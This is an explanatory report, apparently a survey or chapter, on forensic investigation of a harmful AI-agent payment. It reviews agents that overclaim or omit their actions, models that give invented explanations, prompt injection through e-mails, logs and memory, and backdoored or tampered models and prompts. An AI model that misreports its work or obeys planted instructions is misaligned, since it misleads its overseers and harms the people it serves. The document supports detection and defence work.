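The agent will often have written its own description of what it did, which is short and easy to read but can omit most of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such descriptions with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents' final messages mentioned about one action in eleven. When the agents had departed from their stated plans, the messages also tended to shift towards the plan. Summaries normally leave things out, and the researchers draw no conclusion about how many claims were false, because their automated check for this failed validation.

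Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, provide better evidence on whether agents' reports are true. They asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the context window, then used the tool calls to check which files each had opened. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it misled the user by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unopened files. Nobody had attacked these agents or told them to lie, so a false report from the invoice agent would be poor evidence of manipulation.

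Asking the agent afterwards why it paid account 9015 may be even less useful. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a made-up reason into the reasoning of three open-weight models. In one test, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted the thought that Einstein must be left out because he was human and the model hated humans. The models usually left him out. When asked to explain their answers in cases with extreme reasons like this one, the models gave the inserted reason only 1% to 18% of the time. Otherwise, they tended to invent respectable explanations.

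With milder reasons, the figure rose to between 14% and 71%. Planting thoughts this way is artificial, but it let the experimenters compare the explanation with a known cause. An investigator who wants to question the agent should also use a copy, because a conversation with the original may change its memory.

### Written reasoning

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it is still incomplete. Researchers usually test it by planting a hint in a question, finding the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and counting how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% in its own test of 12 open-weight models.

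The rates depend partly on how researchers count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Results differ much more between models, so an investigator would need to know how the particular model behaves.

Whether a model's reasoning records an influence also depends on where the influence enters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that followed the preference, the reasoning recorded a decision to do so less often when the information came through a tool. This was true of all 15 models, with differences of between 8 and 77 percentage points.

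That is discouraging for the invoice case, since an agent typically receives its e-mail through a tool. But Gema and colleagues tested preferences rather than commands, and a blunt order to pay a new account might leave more trace in the reasoning. Telling the models to name their sources did not reliably help, narrowing the gap in seven models and widening it in four.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites a study in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. An agent that has to reconcile three invoices may need to write out its working, but copying an account number from an e-mail takes almost none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model may leave out an influence only because it ran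 out of room to write it down.

Despite these weaknesses, the reasoning is worth keeping. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, while in 11.8% neither mentioned it. An investigator can use a mention to decide what to look for in the context window, even if the reasoning doesn't describe the hint as an influence on the answer.

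Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's reasoning. Pustozerova and colleagues want every word of it saved. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because it varies between model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. For a disputed payment, saving the reasoning seems better where the contract allows it, provided that the investigator treats it as a source of leads. Often there will be little to save. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning, and most of it was very short.

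### Checking the logs against outside records

AgentDFIR, an open-source forensic tool for AI agents, labels actions by how well the evidence supports them. It marks an action as "reported" if the action appears in the model's account of what it did but matches no tool call. A matching tool call in the transcript raises the label to "observed", and independent evidence from the machine or the network raises it to "corroborated". AgentDFIR can also use independent evidence to mark an action as "contradicted".

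For the invoice payment, several outsiders hold useful records:

- The bank can supply the time of the order, the key that authorised it and the network address it came from.
- A network log can show whether the agent's server connected to the bank at 14:07. If a complete log contains no such connection, the order came from somewhere else, even if the transcript contains a perfect payment call.
- The cloud provider may have a record of who read the stored bank key, who restarted the server and who switched off logging.
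- The model provider may be able to confirm that a request arrived at 14:06, even if it has deleted the text.

These records have limits. The bank can identify the key but not the person or program using it, and a network log of encrypted traffic shows that a connection took place but not what passed through it. A second record also adds little if the same intruder could have changed both. A stolen administrator password might let an intruder change both the agent's transcript and the cloud logs, so the investigator should find out who could write to each record before counting it as independent.

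### How much to log

The hashes and structured fields take up less space than the text. A context window of 100,000 words takes up more than half a megabyte, and an agent that calls the model 50 times in one run may send most of the same text each time. Storing each document once, under its hash, removes most of the repetition. Cai and colleagues note that companies often switch off complete logging because of the overhead or for privacy reasons, and storing documents once helps only with the overhead.

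Privacy is the more serious objection, since a log of everything the agent read would attract thieves. Pustozerova and colleagues want the log to include the authentication tokens the agent used, but a thief could use any tokens that still work to make payments. The company can record an identifier for each token instead of the token itself.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each logged event under its own key, so a company could let an auditor read three events out of a thousand by sharing only those three keys. A court could still gain access to every event by ordering the company to hand over the master key, from which the software derives the others. Destroying the master key makes the text unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. Whether this counts as deletion under EU data-protection law depends on the circumstances.

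Short retention protects privacy but hinders investigations. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered agreements to store nothing for approved customers. An operator with such an agreement may hold the only copy of its agent's context windows. Goli describes a case in which an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

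Goli and Ezell and colleagues would both base the amount of logging on what the agent can do, with more for agents that handle money. The invoice company could keep the full text of every run that requests a payment or changes a supplier's details for as long as a supplier might dispute a bill. It could delete the text of other runs after 30 days. It should keep its record of what the agent writes to its own memory for longer, because an instruction planted there may not take effect for months.

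## Tracing a harmful action to injected instructions

Suppose an investigator has used the logs to rule out a stolen password. The agent itself requested the $48,000 payment, and its saved context window contains an invoice with an instruction in small print to pay account 9015 instead of the supplier's usual account, 2206. The investigator has to show four things to establish that this instruction caused the payment.

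| What to show | Evidence in the invoice case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text existed | The original e-mail on the mail server | The sender may have written the text in good faith |
| It reached the context window | The saved context window from before the payment call | The software may have dropped the small print before calling the model |
| The action followed what the text asked | A payment to 9015 and no mention of the change | Another document may give the same account |
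| The action stops when the text is removed | Reruns without the small print pay 2206 | The agent may vary from run to run, so one rerun is not enough |

The e-mail a person sees may differ from the text the model received. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a newspaper investigation that found instructions to AI reviewers, in white or tiny type, in research papers from 14 universities. Software that converts a PDF to plain text extracts these words along with the rest. An investigator should search the converted text, because the instructions may not be visible on the page.

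### Why finding planted text proves little

Models differ greatly in how readily they follow planted instructions. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in cloud logs, the records that online services keep of their errors and events, and asked eight models to investigate problems using those logs. Each model received 32 planted texts, five times each, and ten harmless logs for comparison. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. Shah counted a run as hijacked if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The table gives the results for five of the models.

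| Model | Hijacked | Any dangerous command, planted logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

If the invoice agent had run on a model that resists injected instructions as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did here, the small print would be good evidence that someone attempted an attack but poor evidence that it succeeded. Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands in nearly half the runs with harmless logs, so a dangerous command after a planted text might have happened anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs as with planted ones. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of logs differed in other ways too, but it shows why the investigator needs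 to check that the action matches the specific request, such as the use of account 9015, which an agent is unlikely to arrive at by chance.

A harmful action can be traced to injected instructions even if it matches them only in part. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted text as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, but ran the rest of the command. An invoice agent might pay the planted account but reduce the sum to stay within a limit. A model's recognition of an attack also does not prove that the attack failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 runs, yet issued dangerous commands of its own in 31.

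The agent's standing instructions also affect the hijack rate. When Shah told the models to report their findings without making repairs, Llama's rate fell to 30% and no other model's exceeded 2%. A model's published rate is therefore weak evidence of what the same model did inside the invoice company's agent.

Some of the harmless logs described resolved incidents, including the repairs engineers had made. A model that repeats those repairs is following text that nobody planted, so any harm it causes is a mistake. In the invoice case, a supplier's genuine notice of a new bank account could have the same effect as a forged one.

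### What removing the text can show

The investigator can delete only the small print, leave the rest of the invoice in place, and rerun the agent. If the agent then pays 2206, the small print changed the destination. Deleting the whole e-mail would be a worse test. The payment would almost certainly stop, but it would also stop if the invoice were honest, because the agent would have no bill to pay.

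*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a similar example. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up. The user authorised this payment, even though it depends on the look-up result. If the result instead leads the agent to pay Mallory, the payment also depends on outside text, but nobody authorised it.

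The researchers built 24 sets of matched cases and scored how far each action depended on outside text compared with the user's request. Moving a necessary detail from the request to a legitimate look-up made the action score as more like an attack in all 24 sets, although the action was unchanged. On average, this harmless move shifted the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. The score did respond to real attacks, so it is useful as a lead, but it can't establish that an action was unauthorised. For that, the investigator needs the company's payment rules and approval records.

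*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence based on a narrower test. It checks whether the user's task would still justify the tool call if outside text could supply facts but could not direct the agent. This is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it is hard to measure. When Ahad and colleagues ran the defence on their matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An alert from such a tool would add little evidence that the small print caused the action.

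The rerun also has to start before the agent first read the invoice, with the small print removed. By the time of the payment call, the context window may include the agent's own note that it should use account 9015. If the investigator deletes the small print only from that last window, the note remains, and the agent may pay 9015 again.

### Finding the passage in a long context

If the context window runs to hundreds of pages, the investigator first has to find the passage to remove. Searching for the account number is quick and may be enough, but it can fail if the attacker splits the number across documents or tells the agent to look it up. For such cases, researchers have developed context attribution methods, which trace an output to the passages that contributed most to it.

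The simplest methods change the context and measure the effect. Let p(S) be the probability that the model produces the same payment call when given a set of passages S. There are three common ways to score a passage A:

- **Removal:** p(all passages) − p(all passages except A).
- **A alone:** p(A).
- **Shapley value:** the average of p(S with A) − p(S) over every order in which one could add the passages, where S is the set already added before A.

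Suppose there are two passages, A and B, and the model either certainly makes the payment or certainly doesn't.

| How the passages cause the payment | Removal score for A | Score for A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes it and B is irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| It takes both A and B | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Removing one passage at a time misses a planted instruction that appears in both the e-mail and its attachment, because the other copy still works. Scoring each passage alone misses an instruction that refers to a number in another document. The Shapley value handles both cases, but computing it exactly requires testing every order in which the passages can be added, which is infeasible for a long context.

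In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) reduce the work by scoring groups of passages. To find the five most influential passages, their tool divides the context into ten groups, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until each group contains one passage. They prove that this search finds every responsible passage if any one of them is enough to produce the output, or if all of them are necessary, provided the tool may name enough passages to include them all. In real cases, some passages may only make the output more likely, which the proof does not cover.

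AttnTrace, from much the same team, instead uses attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. The tool averages the few highest weights in each passage, then repeats this on 30 random samples of the context so that copies of an instruction don't dilute one another's scores.

The researchers tested these methods on documents averaging about 11,000 words, each with the same false instruction inserted five times. Each method flagged the five passages it ranked as most suspicious. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all planted passages that were among them.

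| Method | Precision | Recall | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 seconds |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 seconds |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 seconds |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 seconds |

Perfect recall was usually impossible because the planted text often ran across more than five passages. Scoring each passage alone did as well as TracLLM only because every copy of the instruction could work by itself. In a test where two planted passages had to work together, scoring each passage alone found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%. Asking the model to cite its sources can also fail, because an attacker can plant an instruction to cite something else.

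AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which an operator using a hosted model can't obtain. Wang and colleagues worked around this by having a small open-weight model read the same context and the hosted model's output. In one test, planted instructions misled GPT-5 in 60% of cases, but in none after the researchers removed the five passages the small model had picked out. An investigator could likewise use a stand-in to find suspect passages and the original model to test them. The test is needed because the stand-in's attention weights alone don't show what influenced the original.

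These tools also always flag some passages, so TracLLM would flag five even in a context with no planted text. When the researchers planted only one instruction, TracLLM usually found it, but its precision fell to 0.24 because most of the five passages it flagged had not been planted. The results give investigators passages to check with the removal test, but can't show that an attack took place.

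*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that reads like a planted instruction, without needing the model that received it. The tool splits a document where the meaning changes, runs a detector over growing groups of segments, then looks for planted data after each instruction. The grouping compensates for a weak detector, which missed 63% of the planted segments when it examined them one at a time, even after special training. In simulated banking tasks, the tool recovered 96% of the planted words, and removing what it found cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero.

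PromptLocate did much worse on long contexts in a test by Wang and colleagues, where about 1,093 of the 1,173 word fragments it marked were not part of the injected text. It also can't find a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a forged supplier record. Even when it works well, it shows only that suspicious text was present, so the investigator still has to show that the text affected the payment.

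### Following an attack through several steps

An injected instruction may cause several actions, and the one that someone notices may not be the most harmful. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to download some software and upload it elsewhere. Between the steps of this task, an instruction planted on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and clear its own memory. An investigator who looked into only the cleared memory would leave the attacker's key in place.

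The tool works backwards from a suspicious tool call. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each call to the information behind it, and marks calls whose action, target or conditions go beyond what the user's request allows. It then follows the marked calls back to the tool call that brought in the planted text. In tests that mixed logs of attacks with 9,000 innocent tool calls, it identified that entry point in 94.17% of cases, 18 to 54 percentage points better than earlier methods.

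Those results depend on unaltered logs that include the agent's reasoning, which is often sparse or incomplete. The tool also searches only as far back as the last user request before the suspicious action, so it would miss an instruction that entered the agent's memory a month earlier.

### Finding where the text entered the program

An investigator may know which document contained the planted text but not how the text entered the program. Cai and colleagues define the compromise entry point as the function call (an instruction to run a named block of code) that first brought malicious content into the program. They identify the call by its name, file and line number, so developers know where to add a check or a log entry.

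The false share-price report came from a program called GPT-Researcher. An automated analysis of its source code found 1,895 calls that might have let in outside content. The analyst used log messages to work out which parts of the code had run and discarded the calls that couldn't have led there, but this eliminated only a fifth of the candidates, leaving 1,518 to check. The log described activities such as planning and searching, and little in the code showed which activity each line belonged to, so it was hard to rule out more.

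Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, connects the two with a cross-layer graph. The lower layer contains the program's variables, or named pieces of data, and shows how data can flow between them. The upper layer contains the program's functions, grouped by whether they receive input, plan and act, recall stored information or assemble the text for the model. Links between the layers show which variables each function uses.

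The analyst starts with a broad query, such as whether stored documents can flow into the model's input and from there into a report. For GPT-Researcher, this cut the variables to examine from 7,284 to 2,213. The analyst then used the function names to pick a likely start and end point, and asked for the routes between them. Origin returned four routes. One matched the incident, and it began at the call that loaded a document from the knowledge base.

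The eight attacks that Cai and colleagues investigated involved five applications, and each search ended with the correct entry point as the only candidate.

| Application | Where the malicious content entered |
|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, a research assistant | A web search result; a document in the knowledge base |
| Quivr, a chat assistant | A chat message; an uploaded file; a web page saved to the knowledge base |
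| aider, a coding assistant | A code file |
| MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software | A specification file passed from one agent to another |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | A problem report on the code-sharing site GitHub |

Three existing code-analysis tools failed in 23 of 24 attempts to confirm the route, even though the researchers gave them the correct start and end points. Origin's record is impressive by comparison, but it covers only eight cases, and Cai and colleagues did the investigations themselves. Origin also relies on developers to label the functions that handle outside or stored information, although these made up less than 9% of the functions in each application.

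Origin is restricted to programs with a fixed sequence of steps because it relies on source code, which doesn't determine which tool an agent such as OpenClaw will run or what the tool will bring in. SWE-agent was a partial exception. The model chose its steps, but ordinary code fetched the problem report beforehand and applied the finished changes afterwards, so Origin could trace a route from the report to the changes. Origin might work for the invoice agent if fixed code both fetches the e-mail and sends the payment, but probably not if the model decides when to do these things.

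Even a correct route shows only that text could have travelled from the entry point to the payment, so the investigator needs a log or a saved context window to show that it did.

### Text that acts weeks later

Some planted text takes effect long after it arrives. In one of the Quivr cases, an attacker sent a chat message that the program saved in its memory. In a later chat, the program retrieved the message and gave a user false information. Cai and colleagues had to trace the attack in two stages, first from the false answer to the memory, then from there to the original message. They could connect the stages because both involved the same table in the program's database.

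The invoice agent could have been attacked in the same way. Suppose an e-mail in October caused it to save a note that the supplier now used account 9015. In December, a genuine invoice arrives and the agent checks its notes. The context window for the December payment contains only what looks like an ordinary fact about the supplier, so a search of it for planted instructions would find nothing.

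The investigator therefore has to apply the four-part test twice, once to how the note was saved and once to the payment. The October run should show the e-mail reaching the model and the agent saving the note, and a rerun without the e-mail should save no such note. The December run should show the agent reading the note, and a rerun without the note should pay 2206. If the company has deleted the October logs, the investigator may be able to prove that the note caused the payment but not where the note came from.

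Retrieval stores raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one planted document may be hidden among millions. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that such a document must both rank high enough in the search results to reach the model and push the model towards the attacker's answer.

The RAGOrigin tool takes the documents in order of their search ranking and gives them to the model in batches, until enough batches no longer produce the false answer. It then scores each document on how closely the search system matches it to the question, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it increases the chance of the false answer. It separates the high-scoring documents from the rest without needing to know how many the attacker planted. The researchers report consistently high accuracy in tests on 15 attacks and seven collections,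 the largest with 16.7 million texts.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool that looked for documents whose meaning overlapped with the false answer, but an attacker can disguise this overlap. According to Wang and colleagues, both tools have trouble when an attacker splits an instruction across several documents, because they score each document separately. In a test where each instruction was split into four pieces, AttnTrace found between 77% and 87% of the planted passages.

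RAGOrigin also assumes that somebody poisoned the store. It could flag a genuine but outdated supplier record as easily as a forged one, so the investigator still needs the store's access log to tell them apart.

The original source may have changed or vanished by the time anyone investigates. In another Quivr case, an attacker broke into a website that the user trusted, and the user saved a page from it to the knowledge base. The page did not mislead the assistant until days later, and by then the site's owner could have repaired it. A clean page today is therefore weak evidence that it was clean when the agent read it. A website can also send one version of a page to an AI agent and another to an investigator's browser.

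The best substitute is the copy that the agent's own system kept in the context window, the retrieval store or a log of tool results. If the system timestamped and hashed that copy when saving it, the investigator hardly needs the live page. A public web archive may help, but its copy could date from before or after the attack. If the retrieval store kept only the numerical codes it uses for searching, not the text, the investigator may be unable to recover the exact wording. The removal test can then use only a reconstruction, which is much weaker evidence.

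### When the investigator's own AI reads the logs

If an investigator uses an AI agent to read thousands of pages of logs, the agent may obey instructions that the attacker wrote in them. The attacker doesn't need access to the logging system to plant these instructions. Shah points out that software often records the input that caused an error, so an ordinary user can put text into a log by submitting something that makes the program fail.

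Security filters offered little protection in Shah's tests. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages apparently made the commands look routine. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of tool calls at all. One model, Devstral 2, ran a planted command in all five trials, and its output gave the reason that the solution was documented in the logs.

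Shah measured whether models ran planted commands, not whether they reached false conclusions, but text that can make an agent change a password could presumably also make it wrongly conclude that a payment was authorised. An investigator who uses an agent to examine logs should give it only copies and no ability to change anything or contact anyone. The agent can suggest where to look, but a person or an ordinary search program should check each finding against the original records. The same precaution applies to an AI-written summary of the transcript, since the transcript contains the planted instruction.

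### Who wrote the instruction

All four parts of the test can succeed without revealing who wrote the text. The invoice may have come from the supplier's real mailbox, but a thief could have been using it. The supplier could also be dishonest, or one of its employees could have acted alone. The owner of the hacked website was also a victim.

Finding the exact passage can still help identify its author. Jia and colleagues note that on a page with many contributors, it can lead to the comment or review that contained the instruction, and so to the user who posted it. That user's account may have been stolen, so the investigator would then need the site's login records. For the invoice, the equivalents are the mail provider's records of logins to the supplier's mailbox and the attached file's change history.

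The destination of the money is another lead. The bank that holds account 9015 has a record of who opened it, but that person may have been recruited to pass the money on and may know nothing about the e-mail. Records from the mailbox, the bank and the file may eventually identify the same person. The company can block the instruction and correct the agent's memory before then, but it should ask the mail provider and the bank to preserve their records straight away.

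## Checking whether the model, its settings or its software were altered

Suppose instead that the invoice had no small print and account 9015 appeared nowhere in the text the agent read. The number would then have come from the model or the software around it, and someone may have altered either. A good first check is to compare the hashes of their files with those of trusted copies, which gives a much clearer answer than judging the model by its behaviour.

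### Hashing the files and checking the signature

A model usually comes as a set of files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that the model processes. A publisher could post the hash of each file on its website, but an intruder who replaced the model there could replace the hash too. A digital signature is harder to fake because only the holder of a private key can produce it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

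Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which a separate file lists every file in the set with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group known as CoSAI, explains how to check such a list in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If the invoice agent ran an open-weight model on the company's own server, the check would go roughly like this:

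1. Find out from the server's start-up log which files it loaded before the payment.
2. Get the signed list from the publisher, not from the server under suspicion.
3. Check that the signer is the person or organisation that should have signed. A valid signature from a stranger proves nothing.
4. Verify the signature, which shows that nobody has edited the list.
5. Compute the hash of each file on the server and compare it with the list. Look also for files that the list doesn't mention.

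Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign a tampered model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to reduce this risk. The signer proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature then goes into a public log. A rogue employee can't sign a release in the company's name without leaving an entry, but someone has to check the log to notice it.

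NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated the same signing format. But a signature protects only those who check it, and some companies may skip the check because it is slow for the largest models, which exceed a terabyte. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes a check between downloading a model and loading it, with a "warn" setting that reports a failure and starts the model anyway. So even if a company had signature checking switched on, an investigator should ask whether a failed check would have stopped the model from loading.

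An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components, such as its model, datasets and software packages, with their versions and origins. CycloneDX and SPDX are two common formats. Investigators can use the inventory to identify which files to hash and which supplier to ask about each, and its entries on training data can help them search for poisoning. But Sharif points out in a draft internet standard that these formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. An unsigned inventory could be out of date, or an intruder could have edited it.

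### What a match or a mismatch means

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every hash matches and the right party signed | Nobody changed these files after the signing | The model was already bad; someone changed it in memory; the fault lies in something the signature doesn't cover |
| Every hash matches, but the signature is missing or invalid | The files agree with a list that anyone could have written | Who wrote the list |
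| A hash differs | This file is not the one that the publisher signed | Whether the cause was a conversion, compression, an update, a damaged download or tampering |
| No reference exists | Nothing about the past | Everything; today's hash is useful only for later comparisons |

A match today also doesn't show which file ran on the day of the payment. An intruder could have swapped the weights and later restored the originals, so a hash the server recorded when it loaded the model is better evidence than one the investigator computes a week later.

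CoSAI warns that an insider can tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. If the publisher signs the model only at publication, the signature will cover the tampered version, so CoSAI recommends signing at both points. The hash check also misses changes made in memory, because it covers the file on disk while the server computes with a copy in memory. A restart replaces that copy with a clean one, so the memory image taken in the first hours after the incident may be the only evidence of such a change.

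Hash mismatches often have innocent causes. Many people run a compressed version of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and the compressed file never has the same hash as the original. The publisher may have signed only the original, and a stranger may have compressed it. The investigator can try to repeat the compression and check whether the result matches the file in use.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded the software build, including the compiler and its settings, so an outsider could not repeat the compression exactly. The same program can compress the same weights into different files on two types of computer, because the processors round numbers slightly differently.

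However, for four collections that published most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two details missing from the descriptions and rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on a PC-type processor. The eighth matched none of the builds they tried. An exact rebuild shows that whoever compressed the model did so honestly, but a failed one may mean only that the investigator used the wrong compiler. Even an exact rebuild doesn't rule out tampering with the original model, since an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until someone compresses it.

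### Comparing two sets of weights

If the hashes differ and the investigator has both files, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows how many changed, by how much and where. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that even a small edit can be detectable, because anyone with a trusted copy can measure the difference directly.

Liu and Tsai measured differences that arise without tampering by compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights under two compiler settings. About 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations (of the weights in the same part of the model). When they simulated tampering by changing stored values at random, each altered weight typically moved by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as far. The differences between the two compiler settings clustered in the scaling factors that the compression program calculates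 for each block of weights, and the file's descriptive data did not change.

A test that counted large differences detected every tampered model in which at least 0.2% of the weights had changed, and raised no false alarms on the untampered files. But about two million random edits could still go undetected, and a careful attacker needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and none of their statistical tests detected the changes. The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third. They suggest that a test for edits clustered in one place might do better, but they haven't built one. An exact rebuild would expose any of these edits.

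If someone has trained the model further, the size of the difference is less informative, because legitimate training can also change many weights. The investigator then needs to know what the changes do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the difference between a backdoored model and its original into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor was among the top ten. For the invoice agent, a list headed by words such as "account" and "transfer" would be suspicious, although legitimate training on invoices might produce a similar list.

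An attacker can evade the weight comparison by rearranging the model's internal units or by training only certain layers. Comparing the two models' outputs or internal activity still reveals the backdoor in those cases, but fails if the attacker trains the model to avoid the backdoor's words on ordinary inputs. That training doesn't affect the weight comparison, so it makes sense to run both kinds of comparison.

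Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites an earlier method of weight analysis that separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At seven billion, it ranked a tampered model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also count weight comparison among the methods that give only indications. Even a confirmed edit therefore needs to be linked to the payment, for example by a test in which the altered model pays 9015 and the original pays 2206.

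### Prompts, routing and plug-ins

Even when the model's weights match the originals, the cause may be in the software that runs them. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its serving software that had blocked the most likely tokens for weeks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. Nobody had attacked the model, and hashing its weights would not have revealed the bug.

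Many signatures also don't cover the chat template, a small file that arranges instructions and messages into the form a model expects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that uses the template to exploit this gap, and acknowledges that signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack. The system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, is even easier to change because anyone with the right access can edit it in plain language.

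In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process.

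xAI did not publish the records behind this finding or name the person responsible. The precise time suggests that it had a history of changes to the prompt, and the word "unauthorised" implies that it found no matching approval. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's explanation is no substitute for either record. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub from then on. That gives outsiders a dated history, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

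Two months later Grok produced responses containing Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code in the system, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had changed the bot's behaviour. Both incidents followed an edit to the software around the model, so comparing versions would point to the edit each time. Investigators would need the approval records to see that xAI had authorised the July change but not the May one. On xAI's account, the May incident was external manipulation (even if an employee did it) and the July one was a malfunction.

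Amazon's case began further back, in the system that builds its software. In July 2025 an attacker planted a malicious prompt in the Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to a popular code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) and a companion bulletin from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, allow a fairly complete reconstruction:

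1. The attacker submitted a proposed code change, which Amazon's build service ran automatically.
2. The submitted code read the build machine's memory and extracted an access token for the extension's code repository.
3. The token allowed its holder to write to the repository as well as read it, so the attacker added the malicious code.
4. Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0 and distributed it to customers.
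5. A syntax error stopped the code from running.

AWS discovered the excessive permission in the build configuration while investigating a weakness that outside researchers had reported in the build service. It then inspected the malicious code and found the syntax error. AWS recommends that customers check the repository's change log and look for unusual activity by the build service's credentials to find out whether someone has used the same technique on them. AWS doesn't say exactly which log entries identified the attacker's change.

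A signature on version 1.84.0 would not have revealed the tampering, because Amazon itself released the altered software. AWS did publish the malicious file's hash, so a customer can check whether their copy matches it. A match doesn't mean that the extension caused any harm, because the planted code could not run. A customer who lost data that week would have had to look for another cause.

The invoice company can apply the same approach to everything around its model:

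| Part | Record of the change | Possible innocent change |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and chat template | Version history, with the name of whoever approved each edit | A clerk clarifies a payment rule |
| Routing | A log of which model version answered each request | The provider moves customers to a new release |
| Plug-ins and tools | Installed versions and hashes; the supplier's release history | An automatic update |
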